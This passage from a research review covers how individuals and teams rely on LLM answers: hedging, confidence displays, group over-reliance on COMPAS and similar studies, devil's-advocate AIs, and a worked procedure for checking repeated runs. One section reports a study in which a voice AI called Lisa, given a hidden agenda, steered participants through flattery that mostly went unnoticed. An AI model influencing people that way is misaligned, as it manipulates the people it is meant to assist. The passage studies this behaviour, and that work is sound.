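*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that also found that people notice whether an LLM's response is consistent more readily than whether it is correct. In the paper's own experiment with 604 people, participants who first watched a short video presenting LLMs as machines were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent responses. The contradictions were within a response, not between runs, but the result suggests that a few minutes of explanation can affect how people treat inconsistency.

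### Uncertainty in words

A model can also express doubt in its answer, which adds very little text. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people in the United States. Each person answered eight difficult yes/no questions about medicine and could use any source. Three groups also saw replies presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these replies from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and four of the eight were correct.

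One group saw the replies without hedging. For the second group, half of the replies opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the third, half opened with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which replies to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether the reply was correct.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct final answers |
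|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

The group without AI never saw the replies, so its 58.4% agreement shows how often people would have reached the same answers anyway. First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges led to smaller changes that were not significant. However, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups, so the experiment doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear".

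Kim and colleagues' exploratory analysis suggests a possible reason why random hedges could help at all. It separates correct replies from incorrect ones. The figures are the percentages of participants' final answers that were correct.

| | AI correct | AI incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, replies without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
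| First-person group, replies with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, replies without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, replies with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

People in the first-person group caught more of the AI's errors even when the reply had no hedge. The hedges seem to have made them warier of the whole system, and because they could look things up, their wariness did not lower their accuracy when the AI was right. In the impersonal group, the effect was limited to the hedged replies. A hedge raised people's accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 when the AI was right. If those figures hold, such a hedge helps only on replies that have less than a 57% chance of being correct.

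Participants' comments suggest a reason for the difference. People who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI's own limits, while those who saw impersonal ones more often blamed the difficulty of the question or conflicting sources. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future, so companies that sell AI systems might not want them to hedge this way.

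The people without AI did best, mainly because the AI was wrong half the time and discouraged its users from searching. About 93% of the people without AI reported doing their own internet search, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged replies. Based on the figures in the table, the AI would have had to be right about 75% of the time before its unhedged replies helped more than they harmed. People might search less, or more, if they knew the AI was that accurate.

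### Matching the words to the model's confidence

A hedge should be more useful if it appears on the answers most likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. The researchers measured a model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants did not see. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

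The researchers compared people with the models on calibration and discrimination, and call the differences the *calibration gap* and the *discrimination gap*. In one of their illustrations, the model gives its chosen answer a probability of 46%, but a reader who sees only the confident explanation estimates 95%.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o wrote by default. The participants tended to overestimate how often the models were right. In the second, 179 participants read explanations in nine versions, combining three levels of confidence with three lengths. The wording ranged from "I am not sure the answer is A" to "I am sure the answer is A", according to the researchers' university (UC Irvine, 2025).

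The wording and length of an explanation strongly affected how likely people thought the answer was to be correct. People had more confidence in longer explanations even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. When the wording followed the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed, so participants got better at judging which answers to believe. Random hedges can't help people do this, because they appear as often on correct answers as on incorrect ones.

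The benefit depends on how good the confidence score is. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so low-confidence answers were more common than in a random sample. In everyday use, a model may express high confidence in nearly every answer, and some scores barely rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Careful wording can't add information that the score lacks. The main results also cover how people judged the AI's answers rather than what they would decide to do.

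If the contract team forwards the longest and most detailed of its seven "yes" replies, the reply's length may lead the manager to trust the answer more without good reason.

### Scores, reasoning maps and marked words

A reply can contain both solid and shaky claims, and a single hedge on the whole reply doesn't show which are which. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail in showing uncertainty, in an experiment with 192 people, 48 in each group. The task was similar to the one Kim and colleagues used, with eight difficult yes/no medical questions and an AI that was right on four. All groups saw the same replies from GPT-4o-mini, and everyone could follow links or search the web.

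The first group saw no indication of uncertainty. The second saw a single bar with a percentage for the whole reply. The third saw a map of the reasoning, with a central claim, the arguments for and against it, and a score for each. The fourth saw each word on a red background that was darker when the word's token probability was lower.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Correct final answers | Opened a link | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
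|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% | no significant change | 4.09 |
| Reasoning map | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% | 3.96 |
| Marked words | 73.0% | 64.8% | no significant change | 4.16 |

Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Agreement rose from about 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from about 52% to 57% when it was wrong. People's accuracy did not change significantly, so the marks seem to have increased trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

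A likely reason is that token probabilities can be close to 1 even when the answer is wrong, as they were in the puzzle experiment, so readers may assume unmarked text is correct. A word can also be marked only because several synonyms would fit. Some participants said the red words guided their attention, and others called them "visual noise".

People who saw the reasoning map opened fewer links and did fewer searches, although they did not agree with the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people could judge the reply from the map itself, so checking other sources felt less necessary. This is a drawback because the map's scores came from the same model as the reply, so studying them is not an independent check.

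The single score lowered people's confidence in their own answers but did not make those answers more accurate. The apparent drop to 61.7% in the table is not statistically significant.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the displays also differed in design and in where their scores came from. The marked words used token probabilities, while the other two displays used confidence the model stated. The researchers also kept the models' scores roughly as they were, even when they were too confident, so better scores might have helped more.

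Hedges improved decisions in 2023, but none of these displays did so later. People may have become more careful in the meantime. In the newer experiment, participants in the group without uncertainty reported searching the internet for roughly half of their answers, compared with 19% in the earlier one. The difference may also be because most of the newer participants had university degrees and the search box was part of the screen. Checking did not guarantee correct answers, though. One participant who reported verifying the answers carefully, and felt very confident, got half of them wrong.

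### Which displays improve decisions?

Only two of the displays made people's final decisions more accurate. First-person hedges did so on medical questions, and three advisers did so on two of three prediction tasks. Wording that followed the model's confidence and summaries of where nine descriptions differed helped people judge the AI's claims, which is a promising but less direct benefit. Conflicting passages about Nobel laureates lowered people's opinions of the AI, and their benefit for comprehension was small and depended on the analysis. The single score, the reasoning map and the marked words changed how much people agreed, checked or trusted themselves, but not how often they were right.

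The AI's accuracy in these experiments matters a great deal. It was right half the time in both medical experiments, so doubting it was unusually likely to help. Suppose that 95% of people give up their own answer for the AI's, and that a display lowers this to 70%, roughly as a dissenting passage did in the Nobel experiment. Suppose also that the question is yes/no, so whenever a person and the AI disagree, one of them is right.

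| How often the AI is right when they disagree | Correct decisions at 95% | Correct decisions at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 86% | 66% |

The same display helps people when the AI is inaccurate but does considerable harm when it is accurate. Current models are much more accurate on many tasks than the AIs in these experiments, so a general warning on every answer could now make decisions worse unless it leads people to check the answers.

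None of these experiments showed people what the contract team has, a count of how often repeated runs of one LLM gave each answer, and then measured their decisions. The summaries of image descriptions came closest because they included such counts, but they also showed which claims were in dispute, which a bare "7 of 10" would not. A note that the runs differ on whether the schedule of charges applies would probably help the manager more than the count alone, because the manager could then check that point in the contract.

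## Do groups rely on AI differently from individuals?

The four members of the contract team have to settle on one answer. Talking it over could help if, for instance, only one of them has read the schedule of charges. It could also make things worse if two members think there is a fee, two think there isn't, and they accept the AI's "yes" just to end the argument.

### More agreement with the AI, right or wrong

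*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 people who decided alone with 92 groups. Each group was meant to have three members, but some people dropped out, leaving 49 groups of three and 43 of two. Participants read short profiles of real criminal defendants in Florida, with details such as age, race and earlier crimes, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Everyone also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that several US states have used. Group members talked in an online chat room and had to agree on one prediction per case.

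Before this, everyone practised alone on eight cases and learned the true outcomes. COMPAS was right on five of the eight. The six cases that counted came from a set of 30, on which COMPAS was right 57% of the time.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed COMPAS overall | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct final predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

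All three differences in following COMPAS were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Discussion made people more willing to take the advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Individuals followed COMPAS 10 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 8 points for groups.

Groups therefore did 13 points better than individuals on the cases COMPAS got right and 15 points worse on those it got wrong. Because COMPAS was wrong so often, the two effects nearly cancelled out. If groups and individuals kept the same habits with an AI that was right 90% of the time, groups would be correct on about 72% of cases and individuals on about 61%. Groups' heavier reliance on AI is a weakness only when the AI is often wrong.

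Groups may have followed the advice more because many of their discussions started from the COMPAS prediction. The chat logs include first messages such as "I agree with the machine prediction." The software encouraged this by posting the prediction at the top of every chat. An early opinion or number that pulls later judgments towards it is called an *anchor*. But people working alone saw the prediction just as early, so anchoring explains the difference only if discussion made it stronger. That could happen if members start near the same anchor and then hear each other confirm it. Some members also reposted the prediction during the discussion, so the others kept seeing it.

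Groups also used COMPAS as a tiebreaker. In one chat, a member thought the defendant might reoffend and another thought he wouldn't. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," and the first gave in. When groups use an AI this way, it decides the cases that people find hardest, which may also be hard for the AI.

A firm objection could lead a group to reject COMPAS's advice. In another chat, one member wrote that the case could go either way and that COMPAS predicted reoffending. Another pointed out that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first had been as a juvenile, and the group overruled COMPAS. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the advice when all members hold weak, conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member strongly disagrees. Members of groups that correctly overruled COMPAS were also more confident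 than individuals who did the same (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale).

Groups' accuracy also varied less with the defendant's race. Individuals were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about White ones, while groups were about 2 points less accurate. In an exploratory comparison, the 13 groups whose members had judged practice cases very differently from one another followed COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other groups. They were no more accurate, though, and 13 groups are too few to support a firm conclusion.

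The experiment's biggest limit for this report is that COMPAS is a fixed risk score, not a language model. It always gives the same prediction for the same details, gives no reasons and can't answer questions. A language model can explain a wrong answer persuasively, change its answer when someone objects, and give two colleagues different answers. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when group members arrive with conflicting AI answers. The participants were also anonymous strangers with no special knowledge, and in a pilot without AI advice, people were right on only 47.5% of the cases. A team that knows its own contracts would have more knowledge to check the AI's answers against.

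### When groups resist the advice

*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues) found the opposite pattern with logic puzzles. Twenty-two master's students worked alone with an AI, and others worked in teams of four. The paper reports six teams, although its statistics imply seven. The AI looked like a GPT chatbot, but the researchers had written its answers and explanations in advance. Thirteen of the 19 answers were right, including the first nine, which were meant to build trust before the errors began.

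The teams got 75% to 79% of the puzzles right, the individuals 69% and the AI 68%. Wrong advice misled the teams less often than it misled individuals. There were so few teams that the exact figures could easily have been different.

Everyone first wrote down a private answer. Some teams then discussed the puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, and others saw the AI's answer first. In the teams that discussed first, combining the members' private answers would have given 38 errors in 76 attempts. These teams made 32 errors after discussion and 19 after a further minute with the AI's advice. Most of their improvement therefore came after the advice arrived, although Natali and colleagues call discussion with peers the most powerful booster of performance. The teams that saw the advice first ended up slightly more accurate, but they had twice as long to discuss it.

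Much of the disagreement with the COMPAS experiment is probably due to the kind of task. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, whereas nobody can prove in advance that a defendant will reoffend. The contract question falls between the two, because a member can point to a clause but the others may read it differently. Writing down an answer before seeing the advice may also have protected people from anchoring.

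Groups can also trust an AI too little. In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) had 256 people work in pairs to plan three trips, choosing the best of ten routes for each. Each person chose alone, then discussed the choice with a partner, saw an AI's recommendation and agreed on a final route. The AI recommended the best route for two of the three trips. Pairs had to weigh either four or eight factors. Some had exact information about things like traffic and weather, while others had only ranges or probabilities.

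| Type of task | First individual choice correct | Final joint choice correct | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four factors | 76% | 79% | 56% |
| Eight factors | 55% | 62% | 51% |
| Exact information | 87% | 91% | 65% |
| Uncertain information | 45% | 51% | 43% |

This AI was right 67% of the time, so a pair that always chose the right route would agree with it that often. The pairs with exact information were therefore using its advice very well. With uncertain information, the pairs chose the right route only 51% of the time, although copying the AI every time would have made them right 67% of the time. They agreed with the AI just 43% of the time, so they must have rejected at least a third of its correct advice.

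The harder tasks thus led to more under-reliance, whereas the groups in the COMPAS experiment were prone to over-reliance. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju did not test people working alone throughout, so they can't show whether pairs resisted the AI more than individuals would have. They also did not test pairs without AI, so the small gains between the first and final choices could have come from the discussion.

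### Facts that only one member knows

Groups should have an advantage when each member knows something different, but they often fail to use it. Psychologists study this with a *hidden profile*, a task in which each member holds only some of the facts that favour the best option, so no member can identify it alone.

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave 81 student teams a task of this kind. Each team had to choose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate, Gamma, looked worse than the others to each member individually.

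| Candidate | What each member knew | What the team knew together |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 3 good points, 3 bad | 7 good points, 3 bad |
| Each of the others | 4 good points, 2 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |

Zercher and colleagues describe three habits that keep a team from combining what its members know. Members may bargain over the preferences they arrived with instead of pooling their facts. They spend more time on facts everyone already has, and repeat them more often. They also find a fact more believable when someone else can confirm it, which is impossible when only one person knows it. In this task, all three habits favour the wrong candidates.

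Of the 25 teams without AI, 23 chose a candidate whom at least one member had preferred before the discussion. Only seven teams chose Gamma, and in six of those, at least one member had already preferred Gamma.

The other teams could consult Alex, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. In one version, Alex had all the facts and recommended Gamma. These teams chose correctly more often than the teams without AI, and their final choice depended less on what members had wanted beforehand. In the other version, Alex replaced the third member and had only that person's facts, so it recommended one of the weaker candidates. Only eight of these 28 teams chose Gamma, and all eight included someone who already preferred Gamma.

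Nobody told the teams how much information Alex had. Teams with the partly informed version questioned its replies more and trusted it less. They were right to doubt its recommendation, but its facts were accurate, and a team that dismissed Alex altogether also lost the facts that no human member had.

A model given the contract but not the schedule of charges is in a similar position, and it might answer "yes" in all ten runs. The member who has seen the schedule then has to disagree with ten matching answers, and no one else can back them up.

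### An AI that argues against the group

A traditional remedy for hasty agreement is a *devil's advocate*, someone who argues against the favoured option to test it. People often play the part unconvincingly because they don't believe what they are arguing. They may also worry about annoying their colleagues, whereas an AI has no standing in the group to lose.

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) followed up on the COMPAS experiment by testing this with 120 groups of two or three people. The groups again predicted reoffending, this time with advice from a prediction model that the researchers had trained. Members made their own predictions before seeing the advice, and the majority decided after the discussion.

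GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate in 96 of the groups. It argued either against the prediction model or against the group's initial majority. In half of the versions, it only asked three critical questions at the start. In the others, it took part throughout and challenged members whenever they gave reasons for the position it was meant to oppose.

Of the four versions, only the one that argued against the prediction model throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly six percentage points. The evidence for this gain is weak because Chiang and colleagues compared four versions on three outcomes, and if those twelve comparisons were independent, at least one would look significant by chance nearly half the time. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice, which was the problem all four were meant to solve.

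This may be because the devil's advocate objected to the advice whether it was right or wrong. Like the randomly placed hedges in the medical experiment, its objections gave no information about which advice to reject, so they could help only by making members look at the case more carefully. Groups with the most successful version wrote about 200 words more than groups without a devil's advocate, which is some evidence of closer attention.

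Those groups also gave their own performance the lowest ratings of any condition, and rated their teammates' contributions as less precise and less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did. Some participants got tired of repeated arguments, or of questions about facts that the profiles didn't include, and began to ignore them. A current model would probably argue better than GPT-3.5, but it might also persuade groups to reject good advice more often.

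Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, and participants responded more favourably. The researchers formed 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told everyone that the seniors would decide whether the junior got part of the payment. The groups discussed decisions such as whom to promote, once without AI and once with GPT-4o adding a counterargument after about every eight messages. The seniors had information that favoured a stable choice, and the junior had reasons to prefer a more ambitious one.

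With the AI, satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, and from 4.08 to 4.96 among juniors. Satisfaction with the process also rose. Psychological safety, or how safe people feel speaking openly, did not change significantly. Juniors still scored about two points lower than seniors on it, so the AI's objections didn't remove the pressure to defer. The study reports no measure of decision quality, and satisfaction is a poor substitute because the most accurate groups in the other experiment were among the least satisfied.

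### Deferring to an AI that speaks

People can defer to an AI that talks during a meeting as much as they would to a prominent colleague. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 pairs of people who held video discussions with a voice AI called Lisa. The researchers had given Lisa its own agenda. For example, when the pairs set priorities for a school on Mars, it argued for cultural and creative spaces.

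Each pair tried three arrangements. In one, Lisa sat at the virtual table and could speak at any time. In another, it stayed outside the circle until someone invited it in. In the third, it was available only in private rooms, where each person talked to it alone.

When Lisa was at the table, participants openly challenged it and discussed its biases together. But they were also polite to it, partly because their partner was watching. They usually let it speak after they finished a thought, and they often asked for its opinion even when they already agreed with each other, which gave it another chance to promote its agenda. In the second arrangement, most pairs invited Lisa in early and left it there for the whole discussion, even when it frustrated them.

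The private rooms gave people more control, and they brought back only the points they found useful. But they rarely disagreed with Lisa there, and they mostly didn't notice its influence because it came with praise for their own ideas. One participant asked about cooking as a way for students from different countries to bond. Lisa called it a great idea and suggested tracing each ingredient around the world, which suited its agenda of teaching students to see humanity as one connected system. Another pair had agreed to focus on cultural experiences, but they returned from separate conversations with Lisa talking about trade.

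These tasks had no correct answers, so Johnson and colleagues can't say whether the influence made decisions worse. The private rooms resemble a common way of working, in which each team member consults a separate chat and reports back. If each chat has agreed with its user's existing opinion, the members may bring those opinions to the meeting with what looks like independent support.

### How teams judge generated work

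Much of what teams ask AI to produce, such as a report or a plan, has no single correct answer to check against. *Collective Sensemaking in Generative AI Contexts* (Hussain and Sveen, 2026) describes how teams handled this. They experimented repeatedly, looked for cues to quality, asked whether the output seemed plausible, and revised it afterwards. Members negotiated over whether a result was good enough.

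Repeated experimenting differs from collecting several runs and can easily mislead a team about consistency, because people tend to change the prompt between attempts and stop when they like the result. If the contract team rewords its question until it gets a welcome "yes", it learns very little about how often the model gives that answer. Plausibility is also a weak test of a language model's answers, because wrong ones can be as well written as right ones. The influences seen in the experiments can also affect a negotiated verdict. For example, an early opinion may anchor the rest, or nobody may want to contradict a senior member.

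### Have groups ever seen a reliability measure?

None of these seven experiments gave a group a consistency or calibration measure. The two reoffending experiments came closest, with a record of accuracy on practice cases. In the first, one participant cited COMPAS's practice errors as a reason to disagree with it. But five correct cases out of eight give a Wilson interval of 31% to 86%, which is too wide to show whether COMPAS was better than a coin toss.

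The practice record in the follow-up was more misleading. The prediction model was right on six of the eight practice cases, but Chiang and colleagues had deliberately left out Black defendants with few earlier crimes, who were also missing from the model's training data. A quarter of the later cases involved such defendants, and the model was right on only 37.5% of these cases in the pool. Its expected accuracy across all the later cases was about 56%, compared with the 75% participants saw on the practice cases.

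We can only guess how a group would respond to "seven of ten runs returned yes." Members who already use the AI as a tiebreaker might count the seven runs as seven extra votes. The other three runs might instead give a doubtful member a reason to speak up, especially if the group can see which clause those answers were based on.

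## How can a group use these measures during shared work?

People who work together often ask an AI the same question in private chats and compare answers later. Suppose the four members of the contract team each ask the fee question once, and the model's true rates are 70% "yes", 20% "no" and 10% "depends". All four get the same answer only 24% of the time, because $0.7^4 + 0.2^4 + 0.1^4 = 0.242$. At least one member gets a "no" 59% of the time. That member may come to the meeting believing the AI found a fee, while the others believe it ruled one out.

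Matching answers can also mislead the team. Any two members get the same answer 54% of the time, and they may treat the match as a second opinion. But both answers come from the same model and prompt, so a colleague's matching "yes" adds very little evidence about the contract.

### Private answers or shared ones?

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes how private chats with AI can affect teamwork. Three teams of four researchers had 100 minutes to produce a paper with the help of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. One participant called AI a multiplier "for personal work, not team work." Claude gave another team a summary full of acronyms that some members couldn't follow. Afterwards, all three teams wanted to work through the stages together instead of in parallel, and none asked for a stronger model. The sprint had no teams working without AI for comparison,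 so the deadline may have caused much of the trouble.

Some companies now sell assistants that a whole team shares. Anthropic released Claude Tag for Slack, a workplace chat service, in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that everyone in a channel uses the same Claude, sees its activity and can continue a task a colleague started. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with Slackbot, which remains a private assistant for each user.

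When a team shares an assistant, its members no longer get conflicting private answers, but the answer is no more reliable. If the team asks the fee question once, all four members see the same reply, so they can't tell that the answer varies, and 30% of the time that reply isn't "yes". The team still needs to ask the question several times, each in a new chat rather than the shared thread, and collect the answers where everyone can read them.

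The best evidence on private and shared AI messages comes from Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They gave 138 groups of three another hidden-profile task, with three job candidates. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued against early favourites. It sent these messages either to each member privately or to the whole group. It never saw the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't identify the best one.

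| | No AI | Private messages | Shared messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Facts about that candidate known to only one member that came out | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Shared and private messages helped equally with the decision. Only shared messages significantly increased how many of these facts came out, though the difference between shared and private messages was not significant. Participants rated the shared assistant higher on all eight survey questions, and the difference was significant for seven. Some people in the other groups disliked that the AI "had different responses for every group member."

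The gain in correct decisions may look larger than it was, because a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain could therefore come from groups in which two members already had the right answer and the third joined them. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), an experiment with 281 groups, also found that an AI facilitator increased information sharing, but the facilitator had no significant effect on the final decision. In both experiments the AI guided the discussion, and neither tested groups that looked at repeated AI answers to their own question.

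A team can also share its AI tasks and replies within a document. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026) gave 14 teams an editor in which everyone could see each task for the AI and each reply. The AI could comment but not change the text. After a week, the teams treated the AI's output as a shared resource but didn't treat the AI as a colleague. The study used logs and interviews, so it shows that teams can work this way but doesn't show that their documents improved.

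*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of such assistants, notes that new messages in a long shared chat push earlier contributions out of view, which makes them hard to find and reuse. The group should therefore keep the ten runs in a fixed place outside the chat.

### A procedure for the contract question

The table shows one way to use the runs together. No experiment described here tested the whole procedure, and research on groups is scarce. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found only 12 about groups. Only two of those 12 used a detailed model of the group's state to guide an intervention for the whole group.

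| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Each member privately writes down an answer, a probability and a reason | Tested on individuals only |
| The group looks at one shared set of runs | Shared AI messages tested in groups; shared runs inferred |
| It sees how the answers divide and which claims differ | Tested on individuals only |
| It sees the model's record on similar questions | Inferred |
| Somebody checks the source if a mistake would be costly | Inferred |
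| The group records its decision and, later, the outcome | Inferred |

**Writing down a view first.** *Beyond One User and One Model* (Wang and Kuang, 2026) cites experiments with software usability evaluators. Seeing AI suggestions before doing their own analysis led the evaluators to look for confirmation, while seeing them afterward helped them check their work.

Teams have used this order too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. A randomly chosen AI was right 59% of the time. Every team answered before seeing the AIs' answers, so the tournaments can't show whether that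 order helped. But a group needs its first answer to measure later how it uses the AI.

One member sends the exact prompt in ten new chats and saves the full replies for the team. The team should choose the number of runs beforehand so that nobody stops when the tally of answers looks right to them.

**Showing the differences.** In an earlier experiment, summaries with counts helped blind participants find unreliable claims in image descriptions. Several untested designs adapt this idea to groups. Guan and Rieh (2026), in *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*, propose keeping rival interpretations side by side, each with its author and evidence, until the group decides. Wang and Kuang propose linking every AI claim to the quotation it is based on. They also suggest that the software routinely raise objections, so that no junior member has to be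 the one who disagrees.

The quiz teams started with no information about the AIs but could see how each one performed. When the two AIs disagreed, the teams' success at choosing the right answer rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. A written record of each AI's performance might give a new team some of that knowledge from the start, though nobody compared teams with and without one.

**Checking the source.** The quiz teams tended to trust explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, but these were weak signs of a correct answer. Citing specific clues as evidence was a better sign. For the contract, a member should read the clause itself, since a reply can quote a real clause and still misinterpret it. A member whose private answer differed from the majority would be a good choice for this.

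**Recording the decision.** In Sankaran and Banerjee's pilot, observers logged 33 uses of AI. They recorded that the team accepted the result in one case and modified it in five, but they recorded no decision for the other 27. The teams may have decided privately, or the observers may have been too busy to note the decision. Sankaran and Banerjee propose building the log into the tool and adding points at which the whole team reviews AI output, but they haven't tested either idea.

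### What the team could see

A display for the contract question might look like this. The record of 20 earlier questions is invented.

| Can we leave early without a fee? | |
|---|---|
| Answers | 10 runs in new chats: 7 "yes", 2 "no", 1 "depends on the leaving date" |
| Uncertainty in the count | Over many more runs, "yes" could make up anything from about 40% to 89% of answers |
| Same in every run | The notice period is 60 days |
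| Different between runs | Whether the schedule of charges applies; whether notice must go by registered post (2 of 10 runs mention this) |
| Record | 13 of 20 earlier contract questions correct, with one run each |
| Not tested | Other wordings, other models, later versions of this model |
| Check before deciding | The early-exit clause, the schedule of charges and the planned leaving date |

The display deliberately has no overall reliability score. Members could easily mistake "70%", the share of runs that gave "yes", for the chance that there is no fee. The 13 correct answers out of 20 don't give that chance either, because they come from single runs on other questions, and their interval is wide (43% to 82%).

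A better record would show how often the most common answer was right when about seven runs in ten agreed. The team would have to run each old question ten times to build this record. If 15 of 100 old questions split about seven to three, 1,000 runs would yield 15 useful cases, and most teams would do better to spend that effort reading the contract.

Members also need a way to question the display. In *Design Guidance Towards Addressing Over-Reliance on AI in Sensemaking*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest showing a group where its members differ without telling them how to respond. In their untested design, members can point at an AI assessment to see its confidence score and the quotations that support it. For the contract team, pointing at "2 no" could open those two replies and the clauses they cite.

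### Measuring the group's own judgement

The private probabilities let the team measure its disagreement. Suppose the members put the chance of a free exit at 80%, 70%, 40% and 30%. For $n$ members with ratings $r_i$, the average gap between two members is

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|r_i - r_j|$$

which is 30 percentage points here. After the discussion, the ratings are 75%, 70%, 70% and 65%, and the gap is only 5 points. That could mean that somebody found the decisive clause. But the new average is exactly 70%, so the members may simply have copied the "7 of 10" from the display. Their written reasons should show which it was.

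Disagreement also has a direct connection to the Brier score. If the outcome $y$ is 1 for a free exit and 0 for a fee, and $\bar r$ is the members' average rating, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i - y)^2 = (\bar r - y)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The left side is the members' average Brier score, and the right side is the score of their averaged forecast plus the variance between members. If the exit proves to be free, the private ratings give $0.245 = 0.2025 + 0.0425$. The averaged forecast never scores worse than the members' average, and it gains most when they disagree. A team that shows everyone the AI's answer first may lose some of this benefit, because the ratings will be closer together.

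The team can now test whether the discussion helped by recording a joint forecast afterward, here 70%, and comparing it with the average of the private forecasts, 55%.

| Forecast | Brier score if the exit is free | Brier score if there is a fee |
|---|---|---|
| Average of private ratings, 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Joint forecast, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

One contract isn't enough to show which is better. Over many decisions, a lower average Brier score for the joint forecasts would suggest that the discussion and the AI runs helped. Comparing the joint forecasts with the model's own confidence in the same way would show whether the group improves on the AI alone. The group experiments in this report counted correct answers instead, so this use of the Brier score is an inference from how it works for models.

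To measure reliance, the team needs its first answer, the AI's most common answer, its final answer and the truth. Old contracts are useful here because the team already knows what happened. Suppose it practises on 40 yes/no questions:

| Group's first answer | AI's answer | Questions | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 20 | 20 |
| Correct | Incorrect | 6 | 3 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 10 | 8 |
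| Incorrect | Incorrect | 4 | 0 |

The group gave up three of the six correct answers that the AI contradicted, so its over-reliance is 50%. It kept two of the ten wrong answers that the AI could have corrected, so its under-reliance is 20%. Tsuchiya and Baba instead report the share of wrong answers that people corrected (80% here) and the share of right answers that they kept (50%), which give the same information.

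The group got 31 questions right with the AI's help and 26 on its own. It would have got 30 right by copying the AI every time. The group's main weakness seems to be over-reliance, but six cases are too few to be sure, since the interval for the over-reliance rate runs from 19% to 81%.

Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance depend heavily on which cases are counted. Gor and colleagues report over-reliance of only 1.7% and under-reliance of 3.9%. But in 604 of the 666 cases behind the first figure, at least one AI had given the same correct answer as the team, so the team had little pressure to change it. In the other 62 cases, where neither AI supported the correct answer, teams abandoned it 12.9% of the time. Under-reliance also depended on whether an AI agreed with the team. In 31 cases, one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one, and teams kept the wrong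 answer 64.5% of the time.

### Choosing a measure for the work

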